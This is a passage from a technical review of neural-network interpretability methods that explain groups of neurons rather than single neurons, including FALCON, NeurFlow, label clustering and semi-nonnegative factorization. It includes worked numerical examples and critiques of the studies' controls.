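1. Select the images on which the activation exceeds a high threshold, and skip the neuron if there are ten or fewer.
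2. Use gradients to find the part of each image that excites the neuron, and crop the image to that part.
3. Compare each crop with the captions in LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images, and keep the five closest. The comparison uses CLIP, a model that converts images and texts into lists of numbers so that matching pairs have a high cosine similarity.
4. Score each noun, verb and adjective in those captions, then discard words that also describe a set of contrasting images.

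For each selected image, the method takes the highest similarity among the captions that contain a given word. The word's score is the average of these values over all the selected images. If the best captions containing "shaggy" have similarities of 0.30 and 0.33 for two images, and no caption of a third image contains the word, its score is (0.30 + 0.33 + 0)/3 = 0.21.

The contrasting images produce activations similar to those of the selected images in the rest of the layer, but activate the neuron in question only weakly. One neuron responded to komondors, dogs with long corded coats. Its two highest-scoring words were "white" and "dog", but both also described the contrasting images, which showed other white dogs. Discarding those two words left "shaggy", "coat", "komondor" and "corded".

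For a group, FALCON selects the images on which every neuron exceeds the threshold. It crops each image to the area that excites all the neurons, and chooses contrasting images that activate all of them only weakly. Kalibhat and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a network called DINO, in which neuron 763 was active on fly agaric mushrooms and underwater corals, and neuron 1927 on rockets and morel mushrooms. The images that strongly activated both showed only the texture of morels. Neurons 763 and 1007 together indicated coral reefs.

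To find such groups, the algorithm lists all the neurons above the threshold for each image. When several images have exactly the same list, the neurons on that list form a group. The algorithm keeps the group if it has more than ten images and their average CLIP similarity is high enough. Groups can overlap, so neuron 763 can appear in several. Because the lists must match exactly, if a third neuron also passes the threshold on half of the morel images, those images are assigned to a separate group.

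This procedure found between 182 and 293 interpretable groups in each of five networks trained without labels, and 91 in a ResNet-50 trained with labels. Many groups contained only one or two neurons, and the largest contained nine.

### How much the groups add

About 20% of single neurons meet FALCON's criteria, but the share that passed the ten-image test ranged from 0.68% in the ResNet-50 trained with labels to 25.63% in a network called BYOL. Kalibhat and colleagues argue that groups explain much more of the representation.

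Grouping can't cover more neurons at the same threshold. If more than ten images push both members of a pair above the threshold, each member would have passed the test alone. Groups can clarify a neuron such as 763, which passes but is activated by a confusing mixture of images. To include neurons that fail, a researcher has to lower the threshold, which Kalibhat and colleagues consider acceptable for groups.

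The comparison between pairs and single neurons is also uneven. Requiring two neurons to be active selects fewer images than requiring one, and a smaller, more extreme selection may be more uniform regardless of which neurons are used. A fairer test would raise the single neuron's threshold until it selected as many images as the pair. Random groups would be another useful comparison, but the algorithm keeps only groups whose images are similar, so the random groups would have to pass the same filter.

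Human participants judged 84% of FALCON's six highest-ranked words per neuron to be relevant. In another study, participants saw three explanations for each of 115 neurons and chose the one that best described the strongly activating images and not the contrasting ones. They chose FALCON's 86.4% of the time, compared with 13.5% for MILAN, a method trained on human descriptions of image regions, and 0.1% for *Network Dissection*. This criterion favored FALCON, because only FALCON had used the contrasting images to choose its words. Both studies concerned single neurons, so they don't show that labels for groups are better.

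Later comparisons of labelling methods found that FALCON explains too few neurons to be compared directly with other methods. *CoSy* (2024) reports that FALCON's original settings left fewer than 50 neurons to explain. *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery* (2024), whose method can label any neuron, evaluated FALCON separately for the same reason.

### Building groups from the output down

FALCON does not determine how its groups affect one another or the network's output. *NeurFlow* (Cao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by choosing neurons for their influence before grouping them. It explains one class of an image classifier at a time, starting from the output neuron for that class and working back through the layers.

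The inputs are patches cut from images that the network assigns to the class. Each image provides the whole picture, crops with half its height and width, and crops with a quarter of its height and width. Neighbouring crops overlap by half. This gives 1 + 9 + 49 = 59 patches per image and about 2,500 in total. The small crops matter because neurons in early layers often respond to details. Cao and colleagues define a neuron's concept as the 50 patches that activate it most strongly.

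For a neuron $a$, the method then looks for the neurons in the preceding layer that determine this concept. Let $V_a$ be the neuron's top patches, and $V_a^{\setminus S}$ its top patches after the removal of a set $S$ of earlier neurons. The *core concept neurons* are the set that leaves the fewest patches in common:

$$S_a=\underset{|S|\le\tau}{\arg\min}\ \left|V_a^{\setminus S}\cap V_a\right|$$

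The maximum size $\tau$ is usually 16. If removing 16 neurons replaces 40 of the 50 patches, ten of the original patches remain. Cao and colleagues call the remaining share the loss, which is 0.2 in this case.

There are too many sets of 16 earlier neurons to test them all, so the method scores each neuron by integrated gradients and takes the 16 with the largest absolute scores. To compute a score, it raises the neuron's activation from zero to its actual value in small steps, averages the gradient over those steps and multiplies the average by the activation.

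An example shows why the steps are useful. Suppose the later neuron outputs ReLU(x − 4), where x is the earlier neuron's activation, and x is 5. The gradient at 5 is 1, and multiplying it by the activation gives 5. But the output only rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 5. Along this path, the gradient is 0 for the first four fifths and 1 for the last fifth, so its average is 0.2. Multiplying this average by 5 gives 1, the correct change.

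Each selected neuron then becomes a target, and the search continues in the layer before it. This produces a tree of influential neurons for the class.

### Splitting concepts, then joining neurons

A neuron's 50 patches may show several unrelated things. NeurFlow represents each patch by the average activations of a layer's channels and sorts similar patches into *semantic groups*. It tries different numbers of groups and keeps the number with the best silhouette score, which is high when patches are close to others in their own group and far from those in the nearest other group. The search starts at two groups, so even a neuron with a single meaning gets at least two.

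The next step compares the sets from different neurons and joins neurons that have similar ones. The invented layer from the opening section, where each of three neurons responds to two concepts, can serve as an example. If the patches included all three concepts, the method would ideally split and join them like this:

| Patches | Neurons joined |
|---|---|
| Lipstick, from A and B | {A, B} |
| Wild boars, from A and C | {A, C} |
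| Clock faces, from B and C | {B, C} |

Each neuron belongs to two groups, which a partition wouldn't allow, and each group has one meaning.

In practice, the patches all come from images assigned to one class. In the tree for wild boars, neuron A would appear to detect only boars because none of the patches would show lipstick. A group's description therefore applies to its role in that class, and the same neurons may need a different description for another class.

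NeurFlow also combines inputs differently from FALCON. It pools the relevant patches of all the group's members, so a patch can help name the group even if it strongly activates only one member, whereas FALCON requires every member to be active. However, NeurFlow forms its groups from the network's own activations and needs an outside model only to name them, while FALCON relies on CLIP to decide which groups are interpretable.

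To name each group, Cao and colleagues give the pooled patches to GPT-4o, a language model that accepts images. They ask for common visual features and a caption of one or two sentences, and allow the model to ignore outliers. The prompt has no option for patches without a common theme, so an incoherent group is likely to get a caption too. In a second prompt, they show the model patches from groups in consecutive layers and ask how the simpler features combine into the more complex one. This prompt includes the option to answer that nothing matches.

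The method computes the strength of the connection between two groups from the same integrated-gradient scores. It expresses each score as a share of the total influence on a neuron's semantic group, then sums the shares over the neurons in both groups.

### What the fidelity tests cover

Cao and colleagues tested the method on ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet, two classifiers trained on ImageNet. They first compared the core concept neurons with random sets of the same size from the same layer. They used 100 random sets for each combination of 50 target neurons and three set sizes, or 15,000 comparisons per layer. In every layer, removing the core neurons changed the targets' top patches more on average than removing a random set, and only a few random sets had a larger effect.

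They describe the chosen sets as near-optimal, but a comparison with a hundred random sets can't establish that. These are a tiny sample of the possible sets, and almost any sensible ranking should beat them. A comparison with a simpler ranking, by the size of the weights that connect the neurons, is more informative. Compared with that ranking, the loss was lower by 0.082 in ResNet-50 and by 0.013 in GoogLeNet. With 50 patches, this means about four more patches replaced in ResNet-50 and less than one in GoogLeNet.

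The share of a neuron's top patches that are replaced is also an imperfect measure of whether its concept has changed. Neighbouring crops overlap by half, so many patches are nearly the same. Most of a neuron's top 50 patches could be replaced by almost identical ones while the neuron still responds to the same feature.

Another test measured accuracy on 50 classes after removing either the core neurons or all the others. In one late layer of GoogLeNet, removing the core neurons reduced accuracy almost to zero, while removing as many random neurons had little effect. Keeping only the core neurons preserved accuracy far better than keeping random ones, although results were less stable with 4 or 8 neurons per target than with 16. Enlarging the core set by 50% in ResNet-50 barely improved accuracy, which suggests that the original set left out few important neurons.

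These results support the choice of neurons but don't test the grouping, since sorting the same neurons into random groups would have given the same accuracy. A third test, which is relevant to the groups, measured how well the sum of individual scores predicts the effect of removing several neurons together. For single neurons, the correlation between score and effect was above 0.6 in every layer of both networks, but it fell as the sets grew towards 50 neurons. We would expect this if neurons compensate for each other or depend on each other, as in the ablation experiments described earlier. The connections between large groups are therefore less reliable than those between small ones.

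The evidence for the labels is much weaker. Cao and colleagues show the captions for one class, great white sharks, and judge that GPT-4o identified the common features correctly. They don't score the captions against activations or ask other people to rate them.

### Bees, petals and leaves

The image-debugging experiment is the most practical test of the groups. Earlier researchers generated captions for images that ResNet-50 classified as bees, found that the captions often mentioned flower petals, and concluded that the network was biased towards petals. But petals could be common in those images without influencing the classification.

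In a late layer, NeurFlow found three groups for the class, which appeared to represent pink petals, a green background and bees. To measure how clearly a patch $v$ contains a group's feature, Cao and colleagues divide each neuron's activation by its maximum and take the geometric mean:

$$M(v)=\exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s}\ln\left|\frac{a_s(v)}{\max a_s}\right|\right)$$

Here $a_s(v)$ is the activation of neuron $s$, and $n$ is the number of neurons. The score is high only for patches that activate all the members. If four neurons are at 80% of their maximum and a fifth is at 1%, the geometric mean is 0.33, while the ordinary average is 0.64. Because one unusual neuron can lower the score so much, the researchers use only the five neurons closest to the group's centre.

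Most of the images that the network wrongly classified as bees scored highly on the neuron groups for petals and green background. When the researchers removed either group, the probabilities changed drastically and the network no longer predicted "bee". Removing random neurons made almost no difference. The images whose bee score fell most after each removal contained petals or greenery, as the groups' descriptions would suggest.

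This is better evidence of bias than a count of captions, because it includes an intervention. But the random neurons are a weak comparison. NeurFlow had selected every neuron in its groups for its influence on the class, so removing any of them was likely to lower the bee score. A neuron can also belong to more than one group, so removing the petal group might also remove some evidence of bees. A stronger control would remove the same number of core neurons, chosen without regard to the groups, and check that this affected images with petals less than removing the petal group did.

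Cao and colleagues made one comparison with neurons that another method, NeuCEPT, identifies as critical to the output. For the bald eagle and great white shark, removing groups of NeuCEPT's neurons did not change the predicted probabilities, while removing NeurFlow's groups, which contained fewer neurons, changed them substantially. For bees, removing either method's groups changed the prediction. The comparison covers only three classes, with one misclassified image from each.

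### The claim to be first

Watanabe described the roles of groups of neurons in 2018, and Hod and colleagues tested groups for importance and coherence in 2021. Cao and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, they are the first to use groups of neurons as the fundamental units for explaining a network. This is hard to defend as a general claim, since they themselves cite FALCON and the 2022 method HINT as finding groups of neurons that encode the same concept.

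They distinguish their work from those two methods, which they say leave the relations between groups unexplored. The novelty is therefore the combination of automatically formed groups, measured connections between layers and generated descriptions. The grouping step is the least tested part.

### Labelling neurons first and grouping the labels

Researchers can also label every neuron separately and then group the labels, instead of forming a group first and then naming it. In 2023, OpenAI converted each of its labels for GPT-2 neurons into an embedding, clustered the embeddings and asked GPT-4 to name each cluster.

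Transluce, an interpretability platform for language models, uses a more elaborate version. Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026), who applied it in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, describe how it works. An explainer proposes several labels for each neuron, and the platform keeps the one with the best simulator score. Grouping then takes four steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, condenses each label.
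2. An embedding model converts the condensed labels into lists of numbers.
3. A clustering algorithm repeatedly merges the closest groups of labels until the average distance between any two groups exceeds 0.6.
4. GPT-4o-mini reads the labels in each group, writes a title and rates their similarity from 1, the most similar, to 7.

The distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity, so two groups merge only if the average similarity between their labels is at least 0.4, which is an average distance of at most 0.6. Averaging can keep apart two labels that would have merged on their own. Suppose the distance is 0.3 between labels P and Q, 0.5 between P and R, and 0.8 between Q and R. The algorithm merges P and Q first. The average distance from this pair to R is then 0.65, so R stays out, even though it is close enough to P.

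This approach is convenient because the labels already exist and grouping them doesn't require running the network again. It can put neurons from any layers in the same group. A user can also apply it to only the neurons that are active on a particular prompt, so the members of a group at least have that prompt in common.

The main weakness of grouping neurons by their labels is that similarly worded labels put neurons together even if the neurons behave differently. The carton neuron mislabelled "cat" in the opening section would join the cat neurons, and the group's title would make the error harder to notice. Conversely, two neurons with nearly identical activations could land in different groups because the explainer emphasized the topic of the texts for one and their grammar for the other. A polysemantic neuron has only one label, so it can join only one group even if its other meaning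 matches another. Condensing the labels makes these problems worse when it removes the words that distinguish two neurons.

Larger groups are also more likely to include a wrong label. If 80% of labels were correct and mistakes were independent, only about a third of five-neuron groups would have all five labels correct (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The similarity rating doesn't detect wrong labels, because a set of labels can be very similar even when some are wrong. The simulator tests the original labels, but as Dasdan and colleagues point out, nothing tests a group's title against its neurons' activations.

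Dasdan and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 54 moral prompts and counted the neurons whose labels matched a list of ethical terms. In all four sets of prompts, these made up about 5% of the neurons the platform displayed. Some prominent group titles instead repeated vocabulary from the setting of the prompt. The setting may influence how the model reasons, but neurons that only respond to the words in the prompt would produce the same titles. Dasdan and colleagues therefore use the labels to classify activity and leave the question of influence to experiments that intervene on the neurons.

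Grouping by something other than the labels would avoid part of the problem. Each sparse autoencoder feature, for instance, has a list of weights that determines what it adds to the model's activations, and an algorithm can group features with similar weights before anyone labels them. Features for "northern", "southern" and "western" might then form a group for compass directions. One common algorithm, HDBSCAN, determines the number of groups automatically but leaves out isolated features, so its groups may cover only a small part of the autoencoder's features.

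### What people still supply

All the methods after *Net2Vec* name groups without a person inspecting them, but each depends on earlier human work and on settings that a researcher has to choose:

| Method | Human work it depends on | Settings chosen by researchers |
|---|---|---|
| *Net2Vec*, by Fong and Vedaldi | Markings for every concept it can find | Activation threshold, number of neurons |
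| FALCON, by Kalibhat and colleagues | Web captions, for both CLIP and the labels | Thresholds for activation, similarity and word scores; list of excluded words |
| NeurFlow, by Cao and colleagues | Training data of GPT-4o | Class to explain, number of patches and core neurons, crop sizes, prompts |
| Transluce | Training data of the explainer, simulator, embedding model and GPT-4o-mini | Distance threshold, prompts |

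When Cao and colleagues changed the number of patches per neuron from 50 to values between 30 and 190, at least 14 of the 16 core neurons stayed the same on average. The threshold in FALCON matters more than the number of patches, because it determines both which neurons are eligible and which images define a group.

General-purpose models such as CLIP remove the need to label new images for every network, but they work best on subjects that people often photograph and describe. Kalibhat and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP may not cover unusual fields. For a network trained on chest X-rays, they suggest replacing CLIP with a medical version and taking the vocabulary from radiology reports.

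## Groups as weighted combinations of neurons

In FALCON and NeurFlow, a neuron can belong to several groups, but it is either in a group or not. *Net2Vec* instead gave every neuron a weight, learned from images where people had marked a concept. Factorization methods also give every neuron a weight, but derive it from the activations alone, so nobody has to choose the concepts in advance.

A weighted group is a vector $w$ with one number per neuron, many of which may be zero. Its activation is the weighted sum of the neurons' activations, the same sum used earlier as an objective for feature visualization. If $w$ has length 1, this is the projection of the layer's activations onto $w$. Single-neuron methods can treat the sum as one neuron's activation, so the inputs with the highest sums are the group's top-activating inputs.

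Ablation carries over less neatly. To remove a weighted group, a researcher subtracts the part of the activations $a$ that lies along $w$:

$$a \leftarrow a-\frac{w\cdot a}{w\cdot w}\,w$$

Suppose $w$ is (1, 1, 0) and the activations are (3, 1, 2). The formula subtracts 2 from each of the first two activations, which leaves (1, −1, 2). Because the operation removes a pattern of activity rather than the neurons themselves, the first neuron is still active, and the second has a negative value, which a ReLU neuron never outputs.

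### Factorizing a single image

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), an essay on combining interpretability methods, used factorization to summarize how GoogLeNet processes one photograph. A convolutional layer's activations can be arranged as a table with a row for each position and a column for each channel, but the table is too large for a person to read. Nonnegative matrix factorization approximates it with a few groups, each with a weight for each channel and a map of how strongly the group is active at each position.

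None of the numbers can be negative, so the groups can only add to each other. This suits a ReLU network, whose activations are never negative either. The essay reports from experience, without measurements, that the constraint makes the groups less efficient at representing the activations but more independent and meaningful. The weights of each group define a direction, so feature visualization can turn the group into a picture. The reader then sees a small set of pictures, with a map of where each one applies.

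The essay also describes filling the table with gradients or attributions instead of activations. Factorizing activations gives groups that describe what the network detected, while gradients give groups that describe what would change its output, and attributions give groups that describe what caused the output it produced. The same photograph can therefore have three different sets of groups.

Every image needs its own factorization, so a researcher can't label a group once and look for it in other images. According to the essay, any aggregation also loses information, including the kind that makes the activations short enough to read.

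### A factorization by hand

Many language models use activation functions that let some negative values through, which rules out ordinary nonnegative factorization. One could transform the activations first, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that this may distort their structure. Semi-nonnegative matrix factorization avoids the problem by allowing negative weights within a group, while still requiring each group's contribution to an input to be zero or positive. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, applied it to the neurons of language models:

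$$A\approx ZY$$

Each column of $A$ contains the activations of a layer's neurons on one token. Each of the $k$ columns of $Z$ is a weighted group of neurons, which Shafran and colleagues call an MLP feature. Each column of $Y$ contains the coefficients for one token, which are the amounts of each group needed to reproduce the token's activations.

Here is an invented layer of three neurons (the rows of $A$) and three tokens (its columns), which two groups can reproduce exactly:

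$$\begin{pmatrix}4&1&4\\2&0&1\\0&-1&-2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&0&1\\0&1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

Group 1 has weights (2, 1, 0) and group 2 has weights (1, 0, −1), so the first neuron belongs to both groups. The first token is twice group 1, and the second is group 2. The third is group 1 plus twice group 2, which gives (2 + 2, 1 + 0, 0 − 2) = (4, 1, −2).

But this is not the only solution. Groups with weights (0, 1, 2) and (1, 0, −1) reproduce the same activations exactly:

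$$\begin{pmatrix}4&1&4\\2&0&1\\0&-1&-2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\\2&-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&0&1\\4&1&4\end{pmatrix}$$

Now the groups share the third neuron instead of the first, and the first token is a mixture. Both solutions use two neurons per group, so preferring small groups doesn't help choose between them. Real data contain far more tokens, which rules out some solutions, but Shafran and colleagues acknowledge that different starting values may lead to different solutions.

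A new token may not fit the groups. Suppose its activations are (2, 1, 1) and the groups are those of the first solution. The best non-negative coefficients are 1 and 0, which leave a residue of 1 on the third neuron. Coefficients of about 1.33 for group 1 and −0.83 for group 2 would reduce the squared error from 1 to 0.17. The method doesn't use negative coefficients, because a token would then count as containing a negative amount of a concept.

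### From activations to labels

The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2 Small. Shafran and colleagues sampled 20 concepts from Neuronpedia, an online collection of labelled features, and had GPT-4o-mini write ten sentences about each. They then factorized the activations on these 200 sentences, one layer at a time, with $k$ between 100 and 400.

The algorithm starts with random numbers and improves $Z$ and $Y$ in turn. With $Y$ fixed, finding the best $Z$ is an ordinary least-squares problem, which has a direct solution. With $Z$ fixed, the algorithm multiplies every coefficient in $Y$ by a factor that is never negative, so no coefficient can fall below zero. For the token with activations (2, 1, 1), the updates are

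$$y_1\leftarrow y_1\sqrt{\frac{5}{5y_1+2y_2}},\qquad y_2\leftarrow y_2\sqrt{\frac{1}{2y_1+2y_2}}$$

If the coefficients start at 1 and 1, the first update changes them to 0.85 and 0.50, and further updates move them toward the best values, 1 and 0. On Llama's layers, the whole procedure took an average of 3,325 rounds from a random start.

Without a restriction, nearly every neuron would have some weight in every group, so at each training step the algorithm keeps only the 1% of each group's weights that are furthest from zero and sets the rest to zero. A layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons, so each group contains about 143. For GPT-2 Small, which has smaller layers, the researchers kept 5%.

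GPT-4o-mini labels each group from the contexts of the tokens with the largest coefficients in the group's row of $Y$. One group in Llama had its largest coefficients in phrases such as "enacted curfews" and "establishing a coherent code", and was labeled "implementing / establishing". GPT-4o-mini has the same role as the explainer in earlier work, but here the contexts come directly from the factorization, because $Y$ records which tokens shaped each group. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a separate encoder that computes a feature's activation on any text.

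GPT-4o-mini then writes five new sentences that fit the label and five on unrelated topics. For each sentence, the researchers take the highest cosine similarity between the group's weights and the activations on any token. The concept-detection score compares the two averages:

$$S=\log\frac{\text{average for sentences that fit the label}}{\text{average for neutral sentences}}$$

With averages of 0.30 and 0.10, the score is ln 3, or about 1.1. A score of zero means the group responds equally to both kinds of sentence.

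More than 75% of the groups had positive scores. In Llama, the average score ranged from 0.48 in the last layer to 2.99 in the first, or ratios of about 1.6 and 20 if the logarithm is natural. Shafran and colleagues report that the scores were generally comparable to or higher than those of large published autoencoders trained on the output of the same layers. They were also higher than those of small autoencoders that had the same number of features and used the same 200 sentences.

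The small autoencoders were a weak baseline because they were hard to train on so little data. With weak regularization, too many features were active at once, and with strong regularization, many were never active. The researchers trained 252 autoencoders to find usable ones. The comparison shows that factorization works better on a small dataset, but not that it would work better on a large one.

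The score is also lenient. Because it is a ratio, similarities of 0.02 and 0.001 score as well as similarities of 0.80 and 0.04. Because the neutral sentences are about an unrelated topic, a group that responds to every day of the week would pass with the label "Tuesday". Sentences on closely related topics would be a harder test, particularly for groups that share neurons. In the first solution above, the second token has a coefficient of 0 for group 1 but a cosine similarity of 0.63 to it, because both involve the first neuron. The coefficients used to produce a label can therefore be inconsistent with the similarities used to test it.

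### Steering with a weighted group

Each neuron in a language model's feed-forward layer multiplies its output vector by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream. The output vector of a weighted group is therefore the weighted sum of its neurons' output vectors. Amplifying the group means adding more of this vector while the model runs.

Shafran and colleagues gave the models the opening "I think that" and amplified one group at a time. They tried seven strengths, measured by how far the model's predictions moved, and both signs, because a group may suppress its concept instead of promoting it. They generated eight continuations for each setting, or 112 per group. GPT-4o-mini rated the continuations from 0 to 2 on both fluency and how well they expressed the concept. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two ratings for the best combination of strength and sign, so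 it is low if either rating is low.

They compared the results with those from sparse autoencoders and difference-in-means. Difference-in-means takes 72 sentences about a concept and 72 neutral ones, and subtracts the average activations on the neutral sentences from the average on the others. Factorization scored higher than the autoencoders in every layer tested. It also often matched or exceeded difference-in-means, even though it has to find the concept without labeled examples.

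The absolute scores are low, however. The table shows the averages for Llama, out of a maximum of 2:

| Weights kept in each group | Layer 0 | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 23 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.27 |

A perfectly fluent text needs a concept rating of only about 0.25 to reach a harmonic mean of 0.45. The scores also vary widely, with standard deviations of 0.12 to 0.32 in the top row. Some groups steer the model much better than others, and the typical effect is weak even at the best of 14 settings.

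Difference-in-means was also at a disadvantage because the labels describe the groups and autoencoder features, not its own vectors. In later layers, GPT-4o-mini wrote the label from the tokens that a group's output vector most promotes or suppresses. The steering test then measured whether amplifying that vector produces text that fits the label. Difference-in-means had to do the same with a vector computed from sentences based only on the label. A fairer comparison would also use concepts chosen independently of all the methods. The test also didn't include random directions, so it isn't clear how close a random vector would come to even the low scores.

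The table supports the choice of 1% for steering. For concept detection, keeping 10% gave a higher average score than keeping 1% in four of the six layers tested, although Shafran and colleagues describe 1% as the best setting there too.

### What the days of the week share

Because the groups can overlap, a researcher can check which neurons related concepts share. Shafran and colleagues had a language model write 200 sentences about days, months and other units of time, and factorized GPT-2 Small's activations on those sentences. They then factorized the resulting 400 groups into 200, those into 100, and those into 50. Groups for single days merged into broader ones, such as a weekend group active on "Saturday", "Sunday" and "weekend", and eventually into a group for days of the week.

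They compared the most heavily weighted neurons in each group to find which ones the groups shared. The seven groups for single days of the week shared many neurons with each other but few with randomly chosen groups. The Saturday and Sunday groups shared more neurons with each other than with the weekday groups.

They tested what these neurons do in a larger model, GPT-2 Large. After the same opening, "I think that", they amplified either the neurons that all seven days share or the neurons that belong to only one day. They measured the change in each day's logit, the raw score that the model assigns to a possible next token before it calculates probabilities:

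| Neurons amplified | Change for that day | Change for the other days |
|---|---|---|
| Monday only | +2.0 | −1.2 to −0.1 |
| Tuesday only | +0.5 | −3.3 to −2.2 |
| Wednesday only | +2.5 | −4.3 to −2.7 |
| Thursday only | +4.5 | −1.7 to +0.6 |
| Friday only | +1.3 | −2.9 to −1.6 |
| Saturday only | +2.4 | −0.7 to +0.7 |
| Sunday only | +2.6 | −2.0 to −0.4 |
| Shared by all seven | +4.7 to +6.0 for every day | |

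The shared neurons seem to promote days in general, and the others select a particular day, partly by suppressing the rest. Tuesday's own neurons, for example, hardly promote "Tuesday" but strongly suppress the other six days. In 40 of the 42 cases, a day's own neurons lower the score of a different day. The two exceptions are Thursday's neurons, which raise "Wednesday", and Saturday's, which raise "Sunday".

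This experiment is the clearest argument for overlapping groups. A partition would have to put the shared neurons in one day's group or in a group of their own, and either would hide their part in the other days. But the table lacks a comparison needed to interpret the results for the shared neurons. Raising the logits of all tokens by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged, so an increase of about 5 for every day matters only if other words rise less. Amplifying random neurons to the same degree would also show whether such large changes are unusual.

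In a broader test, Shafran and colleagues examined 93 merged groups in Llama and 67 in Gemma, using 873 sentences about objects and their parts. They compared the tokens each merged group promotes with those promoted by the narrower groups below it. In Llama, the merged groups promoted 46% of the narrower groups' tokens and 5% of the tokens promoted by unrelated groups. In Gemma, the figures were 37% and 0%.

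They regard this as strong evidence that the hierarchy is a property of the model and not a by-product of the factorization. That conclusion goes too far, because the algorithm fits the merged groups to reproduce the narrower ones, so a merged group will contain many of the same neurons and promote many of the same tokens. A better control would average randomly chosen narrow groups and check how many of their tokens the average promotes. If the number were similar to that for the merged groups, the overlap would be a result of the averaging itself.

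### Comparing neurons with other directions

Weighted groups are harder to describe than single neurons, but fewer of them can account for the same share of the variance in a layer's activations. In *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) compared neurons with principal components, which are the directions, at right angles to one another, along which a layer's activations vary most. In the first fully connected layer of AlexNet, 42 components account for 80% of the variance, whereas it takes 2,782 single neurons to reach the same share.

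Components always account for at least as much variance as the same number of neurons, because they are defined as the directions that account for the most variance. But a gap as large as AlexNet's means that many neurons vary together. If two neurons always had the same activation, one component would describe both completely, while one neuron would account for only half the variance. In most layers, removing the components with the highest variance also lowered accuracy more than removing the neurons with the highest variance. This wasn't guaranteed, because a network's output might not depend on the directions in which its activations vary most.

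Dey and colleagues also showed 22 people two rows of the same images for each direction, one arranged from one end of the direction to the other and one in random order. In every layer, people were better at recognizing the ordered row for components than for neurons. But the test didn't require them to say what changed along the row, which is harder than seeing a gradual change.

Nonnegative factorization did badly in an earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2020). They built a set of 28 edge detectors that differed only in the spacing of the edges, their angle, and which side was dark. Independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions, recovered all three properties. Principal component analysis recovered two, and nonnegative factorization recovered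 none. The researchers suggest that the nonnegativity constraint may be responsible. A property such as which side is dark runs between two opposites, and a coefficient that can't be negative can't represent the opposite of a group. Semi-nonnegative factorization also requires nonnegative coefficients, so it may need a separate group for each end. People still had to interpret every direction in the 2020 study, which took about two minutes per direction.

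Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, scored interpretability without human judges. Their interpretability index is the average similarity between the five images that most strongly activate a direction, as measured by a separate image network. To validate this measure of similarity, they repeated the experiments of Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel with the network in place of the participants. Agreement with people's choices reached 0.71 for the early layers of ResNet-50, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was worse in later layers, so they used the index only on an early layer.

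In that layer, they compared the 256 neurons with directions from several methods. Directions from k-means, which grouped the images by their activations and used the centre of each cluster as a direction, scored highest, above single neurons and directions from principal components, nonnegative factorization or a sparse autoencoder. Using 128, 256 or 512 directions made no difference. K-means also found combinations in the lower-scoring half of the neurons that were as interpretable as those in the higher-scoring half.

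K-means has a built-in advantage on this index. It groups images on which the whole layer responds similarly, and in an early layer such images tend to have similar colours and textures. A single neuron's top images need to be similar in only one activation. The k-means directions had the largest advantage when Klindt and colleagues measured similarity by colour, and a smaller one when they used object category.

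The human evidence for deeper layers is stronger. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) had 481 people look for a common pattern in the images that most strongly activate a neuron or direction, then recognize the pattern in new images. In both ResNet-50 and VGG-16, people did worse with neurons than with directions from dictionary methods, a family that includes sparse autoencoders and nonnegative factorization. The difference grew in deeper layers. ResNet-50 was more interpretable than VGG-16 only when people judged directions rather than neurons. These experiments establish that the directions' patterns are easier for people to recognize, but not that the networks use the directions.

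A combination of neurons can also help explain a single neuron. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (O'Mahony et al., 2023) separates a polysemantic neuron's meanings into concept vectors. Each vector is a weighted combination of neurons that represents one feature. In the invented layer from the opening section, neuron A responds to both lipstick and wild boars. The layer's average activations are (1, 1, 0) for lipstick and (1, 0, 1) for boars, so these two vectors distinguish the concepts even though A responds to both. The user decides how finely to separate the concepts.

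### Weights, thresholds and residue

When a group is defined by weights, neurons belong to it to different degrees. Neurons with weights of 0.9 and 0.01 are both members, but a description of the group may apply only to the one with the larger weight. Deciding which neurons to count as members therefore requires a cutoff. Shafran and colleagues chose one cutoff to keep 1% of the weights and another to count the neurons that two days share, and a different cutoff would give a different core. Researchers can still compare a weighted group with random groups, for example by assigning its weights to randomly chosen neurons, but the random groups must have the same sizes of weights as well as the same number of members.

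Researchers also have to choose the number of groups, $k$, and how to set the starting values. More groups generally improved the concept-detection scores, but in one layer of Gemma the scores fell as $k$ increased. Shafran and colleagues suggest that $k$ may have exceeded the number of meaningful concepts in that layer. Three ways of setting the starting values gave similar average scores, but as with partitions, the groups could still differ.

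Their benchmarks used fewer than 500 groups, and scaling up is difficult because the method stores a coefficient for every group and token. These coefficients make the groups easy to label, but 10,000 groups and 400,000 tokens require four billion of them, which take up 16 gigabytes at four bytes each. *DUNE* (2026), a study of polysemantic neurons, used semi-nonnegative factorization for comparison and had to limit it to 400,000 tokens to fit in a graphics processor's memory. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the method as competitive with sparse autoencoders in small tests, but notes that systematic large-scale comparisons remain limited.

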